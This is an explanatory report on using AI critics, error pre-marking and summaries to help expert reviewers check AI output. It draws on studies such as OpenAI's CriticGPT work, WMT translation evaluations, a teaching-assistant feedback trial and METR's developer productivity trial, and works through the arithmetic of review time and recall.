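# Using AI critiques, bug finders and summaries to stretch scarce expert review time

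## Why expert review time runs short and what AI tools offer

Expert reviewers judge AI output that most readers cannot, as when a security engineer reads access-control code, a physician reads a treatment plan, or a mathematician reads a proof. AI developers use these judgements to train and test their models. Qualified reviewers are few and expensive, and AI models produce answers much faster than people can check them. In response, researchers have built tools that use AI to help people review AI output.

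Such tools can help an expert find more of the errors in each output or review more outputs in the same time, but a tool may do one without the other. Many studies used crowd workers, students or general contractors instead of people with the training the task required, so their results on either benefit may not apply to experts.

### How human judgements train and test models

Much of a chatbot's behaviour comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two or more answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, which produces a preference label. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those labels. It gives each answer a score *r*, and under the usual Bradley–Terry formula the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means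 about 88%. Finally, the developers adjust the chatbot so that its answers earn higher scores.

Training therefore doesn't penalise errors that reviewers miss, and if flawed answers look better to them than sound ones, it pushes the model towards the flaws. Tests without an answer key have a similar weakness, because people grade the answers and any errors they overlook inflate the model's score.

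Checking AI output gets harder as models improve. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reported that ChatGPT's mistakes had become subtler as its accuracy rose, which made them harder for the company's paid raters to spot. On some tasks, careful reading by a layperson is no longer enough. OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research-level mathematics problems in February 2026, and *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) described correctness as "hard to establish without expert review".

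### The parts of a review and the help for each

A single review has five parts, though reviewers move back and forth among them:

- reading the answer and whatever it rests on, such as a patient's record or the papers a proof cites
- understanding how the answer is supposed to work
- locating the places where it may go wrong
- checking each suspicion, by redoing a calculation, running the code or opening a source
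- writing the verdict, which may be a label, a score, a list of faults or a correction

The split between time spent understanding the work and time spent finding errors differs by field. A reviewer can read a twenty-line function in a minute and spend an afternoon looking for the bug, while the reader of a thousand-page proof may need months of reading before suspecting an error. A tool that helps with only one of these tasks can therefore save only part of the review time. If locating errors takes 30% of a review, a tool that did it instantly and perfectly would still leave 70% of the time, so the expert could complete at most about 1.4 times as many reviews.

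Five kinds of help are in use or under study.

| Help | What the expert receives | Part it shortens | What remains to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique | A written list of claimed problems | Locating errors | Check every claim, and look for problems the list lacks |
| Evidence finder | The passage, source or line that bears on a claim | Checking | Decide whether the evidence settles the matter |
| Summary | A shorter version of a long answer or record | Reading, and some of the understanding | Notice what the summary leaves out or gets wrong |
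| Pre-filled annotation | A draft label, score or comment to accept or edit | Writing the verdict | Judge the draft instead of just approving it |
| Routing | A queue from which the AI has removed some items by judging them itself | Entire reviews | Sample the removed items for mistakes |

An AI model that writes critiques is a critic, and each specific problem it claims to have found is a flag. A flag that proves wrong or trivial when someone checks it is a false alarm. Recall is the share of the real errors that the critic finds, and precision is the share of its flags that are real errors. Suppose an answer contains ten errors and a critic raises twelve flags, six of which each identify a different error. Its recall is 60% and its precision is 50%. If each false alarm takes five minutes to dismiss, the expert spends half an hour on the other six flags and still has to find four errors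 alone. Recall applies to human reviewers too, but measuring it requires knowing the total number of errors, which nobody knows in real work. Researchers therefore use planted errors, which are mistakes inserted on purpose so that they can tell whether a reviewer caught them.

### The 2022 experiment with model-written critiques

The idea of having AI systems assist human evaluators predates chatbots. Several proposals from 2018 relied on it, including debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) tried a simple version with language models. They assumed that help is easier to judge than the task itself. For example, confirming a bug that someone points out should take less skill than finding it.

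Their reviewers were hourly contractors who were fluent in English but had no specialist training for the task. The material was everyday prose from short stories, Wikipedia entries and web articles, mostly news. Each item had a passage, a question about one aspect of it, and a summary answering that question. The researchers trained a model on critiques written by contractors, then asked other reviewers from the same pool to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Half worked alone, while the rest also saw up to eight of the model's critiques, ranked by its own estimate of their usefulness. This second group could press a button to copy a critique into their answer and edit it, so in the table's terms they had both a critic and a pre-filled annotation.

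The summaries came from the model, from contractors working honestly, and from contractors the researchers had asked to include a serious, hard-to-detect flaw. Only these deliberately misleading summaries contained planted errors.

Reviewers who saw the model's critiques reported about 50% more flaws. Much of the increase was in minor flaws, but major and critical ones rose too. When reviewing summaries the model wrote, unassisted reviewers found flaws in 54% of them and assisted reviewers in 78%. Assistance also lowered their average rating from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

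The planted errors are the best evidence that assisted reviewers found more real flaws and weren't just more credulous. Reviewers caught these errors 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help, each figure uncertain by about five points. Saunders and colleagues also asked the people who had written the misleading summaries to judge every flaw that reviewers reported in them. These writers accepted 73% of the flaws reported by unassisted reviewers and 71% of those reported by assisted ones, so precision hardly changed.

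The experiment's results on time were much less encouraging. An earlier trial had varied the number of critiques on screen. The table below shows its averages, and the two hourly columns are calculated from them.

| Critiques shown | Minutes per summary | Flaws reported per summary | Summaries per hour | Flaws per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.27 | 0.74 | 9.6 | 7.1 |
| Four | 5.82 | 1.06 | 10.3 | 10.9 |
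| Eight | 6.26 | 1.31 | 9.6 | 12.6 |

With eight critiques, reviewers reported over three-quarters more flaws per hour but got through no more summaries. They were slightly faster with four critiques, but the difference is within the noise. An evidence finder that highlighted the quotation behind each critique saved reviewers more time, a little under a minute, but they found no more flaws than before. Little of that saving depended on AI, since a simple program that highlighted the words a critique shared with the passage saved nearly as much time.

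The results were weaker for comparing answers, which is mostly what RLHF needs. Saunders and colleagues started with this task and found that critiques sped it up. Critiques written by humans also made a single reviewer more accurate, measured against the pooled judgement of five people, but the improvement from model-written critiques was too small to distinguish from chance. The team then moved on to flaw-finding, where effects were easier to detect.

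The researchers rightly presented the work as a proof of concept. A person can check a summary of a short article in about ten minutes, which leaves little room for AI help, and there is no objective standard for what counts as a flaw. The researchers also found that their model could often score a summary as flawed without producing a critique that identified the flaw. Such a score gives a reviewer nothing to check, though it could still be used to route summaries to reviewers. In 2024, OpenAI applied the approach to code with a critic called CriticGPT, again with paid raters as the reviewers.

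### Research mathematics in October 2026

By 2026 the shortage of expert time was clear in mathematics. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts claiming progress on 372 problems, and Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported the first withdrawals less than 24 hours later. An unreleased AI model had done most of the writing. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro reasoning, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, whereas experts typically need months or years to review a major result before the field accepts it.

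Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* traced the three withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated the argument in one manuscript and affected two related ones. The company also revised 14 others to fix faults in proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. These 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the batch, which is a minimum because specialists had had only days to read it. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

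Mathematics has an unusually strong checking tool in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof. About 42% of the release's main results came with a Lean version, according to Infobae. For those, the computer takes over most of the work of finding and checking logical errors. It cannot establish that the statement it verified is the one mathematicians cared about. As of 10 October, nobody had yet confirmed this match for the release, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

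Two other OpenAI results from the same autumn show why an expert needs to check the match. Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the Lean code for the company's September solution to a fluid-flow problem did not correspond to the proof in the accompanying paper. Hansen thought the code probably did solve the problem, but by a different argument, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). For a result on Yang–Mills theory, a framework in particle physics, OpenAI convened five outside physicists. They checked that roughly a million lines of Lean code fitted the problem and, in effect, left the rest to the computer. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reported that they declared themselves satisfied without claiming to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. *The Yang-Mills Publicity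 Stunt*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics site, disputes OpenAI's account of how well the code fits the problem, arguing that the official problem statement expressly excludes the weak kind of existence proof the company had produced.

Understanding new proofs has proved hard to speed up. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior academic who tried to read the October manuscript on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Another of the October proofs made a number theorist's own work easier, but in late November he told the Financial Times that he did not know whether anyone understood the proof yet, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that researchers think validating the whole batch could take years.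 The release is an extreme case, and most fields that need expert review, including medicine, have no equivalent of Lean to rely on.

### Three questions for a buyer or builder

Testing whether AI help lets experts find more errors requires errors known independently of the tool, reviewers with the training the task needs, and a count of false alarms as well as correct catches. A longer list of comments is not enough evidence. The 2022 experiment used planted errors, but its reviewers were contractors judging ordinary prose.

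An AI tool saves time if it reduces the expert's total time per finished review, including time spent on false alarms, without lowering the review's quality. An AI critic can lengthen a review by giving the expert more to check. The extra time may be worthwhile in a safety audit but not for someone facing 722 manuscripts.

Reviewers who see an AI suggestion may not judge independently, because the suggestion can pull their judgement or attention towards itself, an effect called anchoring. OpenAI acknowledged that its raters sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing bugs that the critic had invented. Over-reliance occurs when people with AI help do worse than they would have done alone on the items where the AI is wrong. In the 2022 experiment, reviewers edited only 15% of the critiques they copied from the model, which could be because the drafts were good or because reviewers approved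 them without paying attention.

Even an expert who resists every suggestion may share the AI's blind spots. Their errors are correlated if they go wrong on the same items more often than independent judges would. If an expert and an AI critic each miss 20% of errors independently, the pair misses only 4% and catches 96%. If they miss exactly the same errors, the pair catches 80%, the same as the expert alone.

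## Measuring what an expert hour yields with and without help

Measuring whether an AI tool stretches expert time requires running the same kind of review with and without it, then counting finished outputs and caught errors separately. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the difficulty is in designing a trial that produces reliable numbers.

### Setting up the trial

The evaluator first needs outputs whose errors they already know. They can plant errors, or pay a separate group of experts to check the outputs slowly without the AI tool. Planted errors are cheaper but can be cruder than the mistakes a good model makes. Some outputs should be free of errors, since a reviewer who objected to everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The tool must also have no part in writing the answer key, or assisted reviewers could do well by copying the tool's output.

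Reviews should then be randomly assigned to be done with or without AI help. If experts choose for themselves, the enthusiasts and the easy items may end up in the same group. Experts also differ in speed, so with only a dozen of them it's better for each to review some outputs with the tool and different ones without it. Half should start with the tool and half without. Nobody should review the same output twice, because a second reading can go faster and turn up more errors whether or not AI is involved. Apart from the AI's contribution, assisted and unassisted reviews should use the same screens and instructions, so that the benefit of a better layout isn't mistaken for a benefit of the AI.

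Review time runs from when the expert opens the output until they submit a verdict, so it includes reading the AI's comments and dismissing false alarms.

### Where the minutes go

The length of an assisted review is a sum:

assisted time = reading time + (flags × minutes per check) + remaining independent search

Reading time covers the output and whatever the AI has written about it. Minutes per check is an average over all flags, including false alarms. Independent search is the time the expert spends looking for errors that the critic didn't raise. Two rates follow from the total:

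outputs per hour = 60 ÷ minutes per output

errors caught per hour = outputs per hour × errors per output × recall

The numbers in this example are illustrative and come from no study. Every output contains exactly one error.

| | Expert alone | Expert with critic |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | part of the 40 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Checking flags | none | 6 × 3 = 18 minutes |
| Independent search | part of the 40 minutes | 10 minutes |
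| Total per output | 40 minutes | 38 minutes |
| Recall | 50% | 75% |
| Outputs per hour | 1.5 | 1.58 |
| Errors caught per hour | 0.75 | 1.18 |

With the critic, the expert catches 58% more errors per hour but finishes only 5% more outputs. Over a batch of 100 outputs, the expert catches 75 errors instead of 50 and works about 63 hours instead of 67. Reviews in OpenAI's CriticGPT work were of similar length, at about 50 minutes each.

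Each output has one error, so at least five of the six flags are false alarms, unless two flags point to the same error. Dismissing five takes 15 of the 38 minutes. A seventh flag would bring the review to 41 minutes, longer than working alone, but errors caught per hour would not fall below the unassisted 0.75 until the critic raised 14 flags per output.

Errors caught per hour can also mislead, because it can rise when experts skim. Suppose the expert comes to trust the critic and skips the ten-minute search, so that each review takes 28 minutes and recall drops to 60%. Outputs per hour rise to 2.14 and errors caught per hour to 1.29, but 40% of the errors get through instead of 25%. That makes the review worse for a safety audit, so a trial should report recall alongside the two rates.

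### Translators with errors marked in advance

Machine translation suits this kind of trial because each judgement takes about a minute and researchers need thousands of them. The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) uses human raters to rank translation systems, and it takes more judgements to separate the systems as they approach human quality. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a quicker rating procedure, known as ESA. The rater marks each faulty stretch of a translation as a minor or major error, then scores the whole translation from 0 to 100. ESA drops the error categories of an older procedure, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which requires specially trained raters.

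In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) hired 21 professional translators, all native German speakers, to judge translations from English. A GPT-4-based tool marked the errors first, and the translators could delete, change or add marks before giving a score. The tool did not propose a score. The material came from WMT's 2023 evaluation and consisted of 207 segments averaging 18 words, each in 13 versions, one of them by a human translator.

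| | Translator alone | Translator with AI marks |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per segment | 58 | 52 |
| Segments per hour (calculated) | 62 | 69 |
| Error marks per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Seconds per error mark | 71 | 31 |
| Planted errors marked | 56% | 71% |

The headline result is that time per error mark fell by more than half. Time per segment fell by only about a tenth, so a project with a fixed number of translations to judge would save little. (The unassisted averages of 58 seconds and 0.45 marks would give about 129 seconds per mark, so the 71 must rest on another way of averaging.)

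The number of error marks may overstate how many errors were caught. The tool alone produced 1.51 marks per segment, so most of the 1.63 in the assisted total were probably AI marks that translators had left in place or adjusted. Nobody had an answer key for the natural errors, so some of those marks may be false alarms that a translator didn't bother to delete.

There is some reason to think many were real. *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) used news text from the same WMT evaluation and professional translators who regularly do MQM work. Before seeing anyone else's marks, these raters found 2.7 times as many errors as the two automatic systems, one of which was the GPT-4 tool that Zouhar and Kocmi's team had used. If careful raters find more errors than the AI, the unassisted ESA raters, who made 0.45 marks per segment, probably missed many.

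The planted errors give firmer evidence. In 12 checks per 100 segments, Zouhar and colleagues damaged a translation and kept the AI's marks off the damage. Assisted translators still marked the damaged words more often than unassisted translators did, but they less often scored the damaged version below the intact one (76% against 86%). The planted errors were crude, so a translator who notices them may still miss a subtly wrong verb. In one example, the words "squirrels are never" replaced the end of a sentence about a postponed meeting.

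The researchers also looked for automation bias, the habit of accepting whatever a machine proposes. Translators made about as many edits at the end of the job as at the start, so they didn't seem to grow careless. They accepted 84% of the AI's marks in the document just before a damaged one and 73% in the document just after, which suggests that they noticed the AI's failure and became warier. But these figures only measure how often translators changed the marks, not whether the changes were right.

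Different translators worked in the two conditions, so part of the six-second difference may reflect who they were. Practice favored the unassisted translators, who each handled more segments and so had longer to speed up. Assisted translators also often spent time moving a mark by a few characters, which required deleting and redrawing it, even though its exact position did not affect the score. Zouhar and colleagues suggest telling raters to leave approximately correct marks alone.

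Needing fewer judgements could save more time. The researchers estimated that 2,000 assisted judgements would give as reliable a ranking of the translation systems as 2,500 unassisted ones. At the measured speeds, that would take about 29 hours instead of 40, a much bigger reduction than the one-tenth saved per segment. A ranking counts as reliable if the ranking from part of the data matches the ranking from all of it. Raters who start from the same AI marks will tend to agree whether or not the marks are right, and the GPT-4 tool did very well on this measure by itself. The 11 hours are therefore a saving only if the AI's marks don't bias the ranking.

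Riley and colleagues also found only small savings in time. Editing AI marks took their raters 12% less time than annotating from scratch for Chinese–English and 2% less for English–German. These raters had already annotated the same translations, so familiarity could explain some or all of the savings. Familiarity could also explain part of the reported gain in quality, since raters who simply went back over their own earlier work found errors they had missed.

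That study did directly test whether raters would remove bad flags. The researchers mixed false error marks with a human rater's marks in one document per language pair, and didn't tell the raters where any of the marks came from. Raters left 12.8% of the false marks untouched in Chinese–English and 24.8% in English–German. A few raters accounted for much of this, including one who kept 78.8%, so an average over experts can hide a reviewer who approves nearly everything.

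#### A comparison without AI

Changing the screen layout saved more time than the AI marks did. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators judged English–Japanese translations one at a time or in groups of two, three or four. Each translator worked in every condition, in random order. Showing three translations of the same text together cut the average time per segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, partly because the translator had to take in the source only once.

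That raises output by 45%, from 46 segments an hour to 67. Error marks per segment fell from 1.9 to 1.5, so marks per hour rose by only about 15%. Pre-marking errors had the opposite effect, producing many more marks but hardly more segments. Raters agreed more when they saw three translations together, which suggests they weren't just rushing, but without an answer key, the missing marks could be missed errors or avoided false alarms. A buyer should compare an AI tool with cheap changes, such as showing translations together, as well as with current practice.

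WMT has moved towards the side-by-side layout. In 2025 its professional annotators used ESA for all but two of the language pairs they evaluated (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). For 2026 WMT plans to use contrastive ESA (WMT, 2026). The software for the 2026 evaluation offers AI pre-marking as an option (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026, *Pearmut*), but this does not show that WMT's annotators work from AI marks.

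WMT also uses its human annotations as the correct answers when it tests automatic error detectors. If one detector had supplied the first draft of those annotations, the test would favour that detector and others like it, so Zouhar and colleagues advise against pre-marking in this situation.

### Teaching assistants with AI comments

In the second trial, reviewers gave better feedback but saved no time. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) tested a system called FeedbackWriter in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan. The reviewers were 11 teaching assistants who had earned an A or A+ in the course and completed a semester's training in giving feedback. They weren't professional economists, and they were judging student essays, not AI output.

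The researchers randomly assigned the assistants to work with or without AI on the first assignment, then swapped the groups for the second. The trial covered 354 students and 1,366 essays. For each point on the marking checklist, GPT-4o highlighted the relevant sentences, judged whether the student had met the requirement and drafted a comment. The final comment box started empty, so assistants had to choose to insert the AI's draft. Assistants working without AI had the same layout, checklist and collection of past comments.

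Grading took about as long with AI as without it, but assistants with AI wrote more comments. On first drafts, they averaged 10.5 comments versus 6.6 without AI for the first assignment, and 15.1 versus 7.5 for the second, though some of the extra comments were praise. The comments were also more useful by the study's measures. GPT-4.1, which the researchers had checked against human labels, rated as actionable 89% of the assisted comments about problems or solutions and 76% of the unassisted ones.

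The checklists produced about 35 AI judgements per essay, which makes the lack of a time saving less surprising. If confirming each one took ten seconds, an assistant would spend nearly six minutes on checks before editing any comments. Lu and colleagues list checking suggestions one by one and editing manually as main uses of time. Better instructions can reduce the corrections. Assistants reversed 4.7 AI judgements per first draft on the first assignment and only 0.7 on the second, which the researchers attribute to a clearer checklist.

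Students who received AI-assisted feedback scored about five percentage points higher on their final drafts than comparable students, which amounts to roughly two more checklist items met. But GPT-4o scored the drafts, using the same procedure that had generated the suggestions. If the feedback steered students towards writing that GPT-4o scores highly, their scores would rise even if a human reader saw less improvement. A human expert who spent more than 13 hours rescoring 60 essays agreed with GPT-4o on 84.6% of the checklist items. That supports the scores in general but doesn't rule out this effect. The two groups did about equally well on a later test, which people graded without knowing which feedback each student had received.

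In interviews, the assistants said the AI tended to be too strict, and several preferred that to an AI that was too lenient. They could check the highlighted sentences and reverse the judgement when the AI wrongly marked a requirement as missing, but nothing prompted them to look again when it wrongly marked one as met. One assistant worried that "I might skip over something." Assistants corrected 11.3% of the AI's judgements overall, but nobody knows how many lenient errors they left uncorrected.

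Lu and colleagues conclude that designers facing this trade-off can make the AI stricter. This is good advice where a check takes seconds. But suppose that in the illustrative example, where a check takes three minutes, a stricter critic adds four flags and raises recall from 75% to 85%. A review then takes 50 minutes, so outputs reviewed per hour fall to 1.2 and errors caught per hour fall from 1.18 to 1.02, though fewer errors get through.

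### Felt savings and measured savings

All the teaching assistants interviewed said the AI suggestions saved time, and one said that feedback was "much quicker with the AI." The system's logs showed no reduction in grading time. These findings are compatible because the assistants wrote more comments in the same time, so each comment took about 37% less time on the first assignment and half as much time on the second. The assistants may have noticed how quickly a good comment appeared but not how many more they were writing. Cutting a department's grading hours based on those interviews would have been a mistake.

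The best-known comparison of expert work with and without AI comes from programming. The research organisation METR ran a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. The tasks averaged two hours, and METR randomly assigned each one to allow or forbid AI. The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. *IACDM* (2026), a paper on software development methods, cites the developers' mistaken belief as its main motivation.

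On a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers would have expected to take 76 minutes with it and afterward believed they had taken about 80, but they would actually have taken 119. Economists and machine-learning experts who forecast the result for METR also expected too much of the AI. Most of this work was writing code, so the 19% slowdown is weak evidence about review. The lesson for review is that experienced people can be wrong even about whether a tool sped them up or slowed them down, on work they know well and have just finished.

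The measured effect of AI help depends partly on how the results are averaged. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a re-analysis of METR's data, shows that AI made tasks take 19% longer when proportional changes are averaged across tasks, but added 24% to total hours, a measure that gives long tasks more weight. An organisation that pays experts by the hour needs the second figure. Evaluators should choose the measure before the trial, because otherwise whoever reports the result can pick the more flattering number.

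Because the study had only 16 developers, the re-analysis puts the 19% slowdown within a range from about zero to 42%, so the slowdown is less certain than the headline figure suggests. METR's own range just excludes zero. Both ranges are far from the 20% time saving the developers believed they had made.

Newer tools may well save time on the same kind of work. *Counting the Bandages* reports that in METR's follow-up from late 2025, returning developers took 18% or 25% less time with AI, depending on which average is used. That result comes from nine people, and METR warns that the way developers and tasks entered the follow-up may have skewed it. An organisation that changes its AI model or review software would need to time its own experts again.

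## Building a critic whose flags are worth checking

A critic saves an expert time only if enough of its flags are real to justify checking them. Builders can influence this during training, when the model learns which problems to raise, and afterwards, when they choose how many flags to show. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes both stages for CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that OpenAI trained to find mistakes in ChatGPT's Python code.

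The reviewers came from the pool of contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers for training. These contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and could run the code and consult manuals. They were better qualified than crowd workers but sometimes lacked the specialist knowledge a task needed, such as familiarity with a particular Python library.

### How OpenAI trained the critic

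Most of the training data came from the following procedure.

1. A contractor takes a programming question and ChatGPT's answer, and edits the code to add a subtle bug. In the paper's illustration, a function that should create *n* separate lists returns *n* references to one list, so a change to one changes them all.
2. The contractor describes the bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They also run an existing critic on the damaged code and look for a trickier bug if the critic finds the first one too easily. The target was a bug that the critic missed in at least one of three attempts, though OpenAI did not strictly enforce this.
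3. The same contractor compares four critiques of the damaged code, three from AI models and one made from their own description. They rate each from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it mentions the planted bug, whether it misses any other severe problem, whether it contains a nitpick or a fake problem, and how good it is overall.
4. A reward model learns to predict the overall ratings.
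5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the critic so that its critiques earn higher scores from the reward model.

ChatGPT already makes plenty of mistakes, but planting more is useful because a contractor who has just planted a bug can check whether the critique mentions it. Someone rating a critique of ordinary code has to decide whether each claim is true and whether the critique missed anything important, which is the same difficult review that the critic is meant to help with.

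Contractors agreed more often about whether a critique included the known bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. They also agreed more about which of two critiques was better overall when they had a description of a known bug. More consistent ratings give the reward model a clearer target. Planting bugs also guarantees that there is something to find, whereas many ordinary answers contain no severe error, so a critic learns little from them. Critics trained only on unmodified code did far worse, although GPT-4, not people, graded that comparison.

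The drawback is that the critic becomes good at finding the kinds of bug that contractors think of planting. McAleese and colleagues found that it learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted ones. On natural errors, the trained critic could be less comprehensive than an ordinary ChatGPT model prompted for a critique, partly because training had made it more cautious about raising doubtful points.

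### Setting the length of a critique

To recover some of that coverage, the researchers added a search that runs each time someone uses the critic. A CriticGPT critique is a series of highlights, each of which quotes a piece of the code and comments on what is wrong with it. The search forces the model to start a new highlight, generates four versions, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and extends each of those in four ways. After four rounds it has 28 critiques of varying lengths, and it picks the one with the highest value of

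reward score + length modifier × number of highlights

Suppose a critique with two highlights has a reward score of 1.0 and one with five highlights scores 0.7. If the length modifier adds 0.05 per highlight, the totals are 1.10 and 0.95, so the search returns the short critique. Raising the modifier to 0.15 changes the totals to 1.30 and 1.45, so the search returns the long one. The operator can therefore get more or fewer flags without retraining the model. The study's four settings averaged two, three, four and five highlights, and CriticGPT's standard setting was the one that averaged four.

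Longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more false alarms. The researchers did not know which length would produce the best training data for ChatGPT. To find out, they would have had to collect a separate set of human labels and train a separate chatbot for each length, which was too expensive.

### What CriticGPT caught

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more planted bugs than contractors reviewing the code without AI help. The paper plots these catch rates without printing the percentages. Contractors had tried to plant bugs that an AI critic would miss, which probably put the AI at a disadvantage. The researchers attribute the contractors' lower score mainly to their shorter reviews, then to gaps in their specialist knowledge, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. They say some people could surely outperform the models, so the result doesn't show that CriticGPT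 beat expert programmers.

Training a model specifically to write critiques helped a great deal. By a rough extrapolation, ordinary ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much computing power in initial training to catch as many planted bugs as the trained critic caught without the search.

The researchers also tested the critic on natural errors, which were ChatGPT mistakes that an earlier contractor had found and described. Contractors compared critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

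| Comparison on natural errors | How often contractors preferred the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a contractor alone | 62.8% |
| Contractor with CriticGPT against a contractor alone | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% |

A rate of 50% would mean no preference, and each figure is uncertain by two or three points at the paper's fairly loose 69% confidence level. The middle row is the basis for the claim in OpenAI's announcement that people with CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time." That percentage is how often a second contractor, comparing two written critiques, preferred the one written with CriticGPT's help. It doesn't mean that assisted reviewers found 60% more errors or were right 60% of the time.

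Adding a contractor to CriticGPT reduced false alarms. Contractors working alone raised the fewest nitpicks and invented bugs, CriticGPT alone raised many more, and the two together fell in between. For a given level of comprehensiveness, the teams raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT did at any length setting. Adding a contractor did not make CriticGPT's critiques more popular, since 60.4% and 62.8% are too close to separate. It didn't make them more comprehensive either, although contractors wrote much more comprehensive critiques with CriticGPT's help than without it.

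How contractors used the tool probably explains this. The critic's comments were already in the answer box when contractors started, and they commonly kept a comment unchanged or deleted it. They less often reworded one or added their own. They were mostly filtering the critic's list, which can improve precision but can't raise recall above the critic's own.

In one of the paper's examples, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir", and its code checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT pointed out that another folder whose name starts the same way would pass the check, which is a real security hole, but it overstated the severity of other problems in the same critique. In another example, about encryption, at least one of its comments described a bug that didn't exist. A reviewer who doesn't know the encryption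 library may need to read its documentation before they can filter out that comment.

A low suspicion score from a model is a poor reason to skip a written critique. In 2022, OpenAI's summary critic could often score a summary as flawed without identifying the flaw, but critiques can also catch flaws that a score misses. McAleese and colleagues trained separate classifiers to predict whether someone had tampered with a code answer. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time.

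#### Errors in answers rated flawless

The researchers then ran CriticGPT, without the search, on a large set of ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had already rated "flawless". Most of these answers weren't code, so the critic was working outside its training. Whenever it claimed to find a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique in view. In 24% of those reviews, the contractor said the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check, contractors reviewed "flawless" answers again without critiques and gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of them.

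The 24% is a share of the answers the critic had flagged, while the 6% is a share of "flawless" answers in general. Suppose 6% of all the answers are bad enough for any second reviewer to notice, and the critic flags a quarter of the answers, including all the bad ones. Then 24% of the flagged answers would be bad, and reviewers could have noticed the problems without the critiques.

The researchers couldn't measure the effect of reading the critiques because no other contractors reviewed the same flagged answers without them. These answers also had no planted errors to check the critiques against, so mistaken critiques may have persuaded some contractors to lower a rating. Even so, the result suggests the critic was good at picking answers that deserved a second look. When the team prioritized answers whose critiques had the highest reward scores, contractors were more likely to find a real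 problem and saw fewer invented ones.

#### What the study left open

Unassisted contractors took a median of about 50 minutes to write a critique. The paper and its appendix give no time for contractors with CriticGPT, so the paper shows that the critic improved reviews, but not that contractors completed more of them per hour. The researchers note that few long-term studies of AI-assisted review track contractors' productivity.

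They also assumed that catching more bugs leads to better training labels and eventually to a better chatbot. Testing this would have required training chatbots with and without assisted reviewers. They point out that a critic might add its own consistent biases to the labels, which could make the trained model worse.

One experiment measured whether critiques led people to more correct judgements. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult competition programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference. The researchers suspect this was because they had generated many solutions to find wrong ones that could fool people, but gave the critic only one attempt at each critique. The result is weak evidence about current models, which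 can spend far more computing power on a review. It does suggest testing a critic on the errors its users find hardest to spot, because success on easier ones may not carry over.

All of this work involved short pieces of code with errors that a critic could point to in one place. CriticGPT could not open other files in a project, and the researchers didn't test bugs caused by interactions among several distant lines.

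### The cost of five more flags

Whether to show more flags depends on what else the expert could do with the time. For any proposed increase in length, the expert time needed to catch each additional error is

(extra flags × minutes per check) ÷ (extra recall × errors per output)

Suppose each output contains one error. A longer critique adds five flags, each of which takes four minutes to check, and raises recall by 15 percentage points. The expert spends 20 more minutes per output and catches 0.15 more errors, or about 133 minutes per extra error. An unaided expert who takes 40 minutes per output and has 50% recall spends 80 minutes per error. If unreviewed outputs are waiting, the expert would catch more errors per hour by starting another one, even without AI help, than by checking the five extra flags.

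An unaided expert takes 80 minutes per error, so a 15-point gain in recall saves 12 minutes. Checking the longer critique's five extra flags takes 20 minutes, at four minutes each, so recall would have to rise by 25 points to make up for that time. With a 15-point gain, the time saved would equal the time spent checking if the critique added three flags instead of five, or if the expert could check each of the five in 2.4 minutes.

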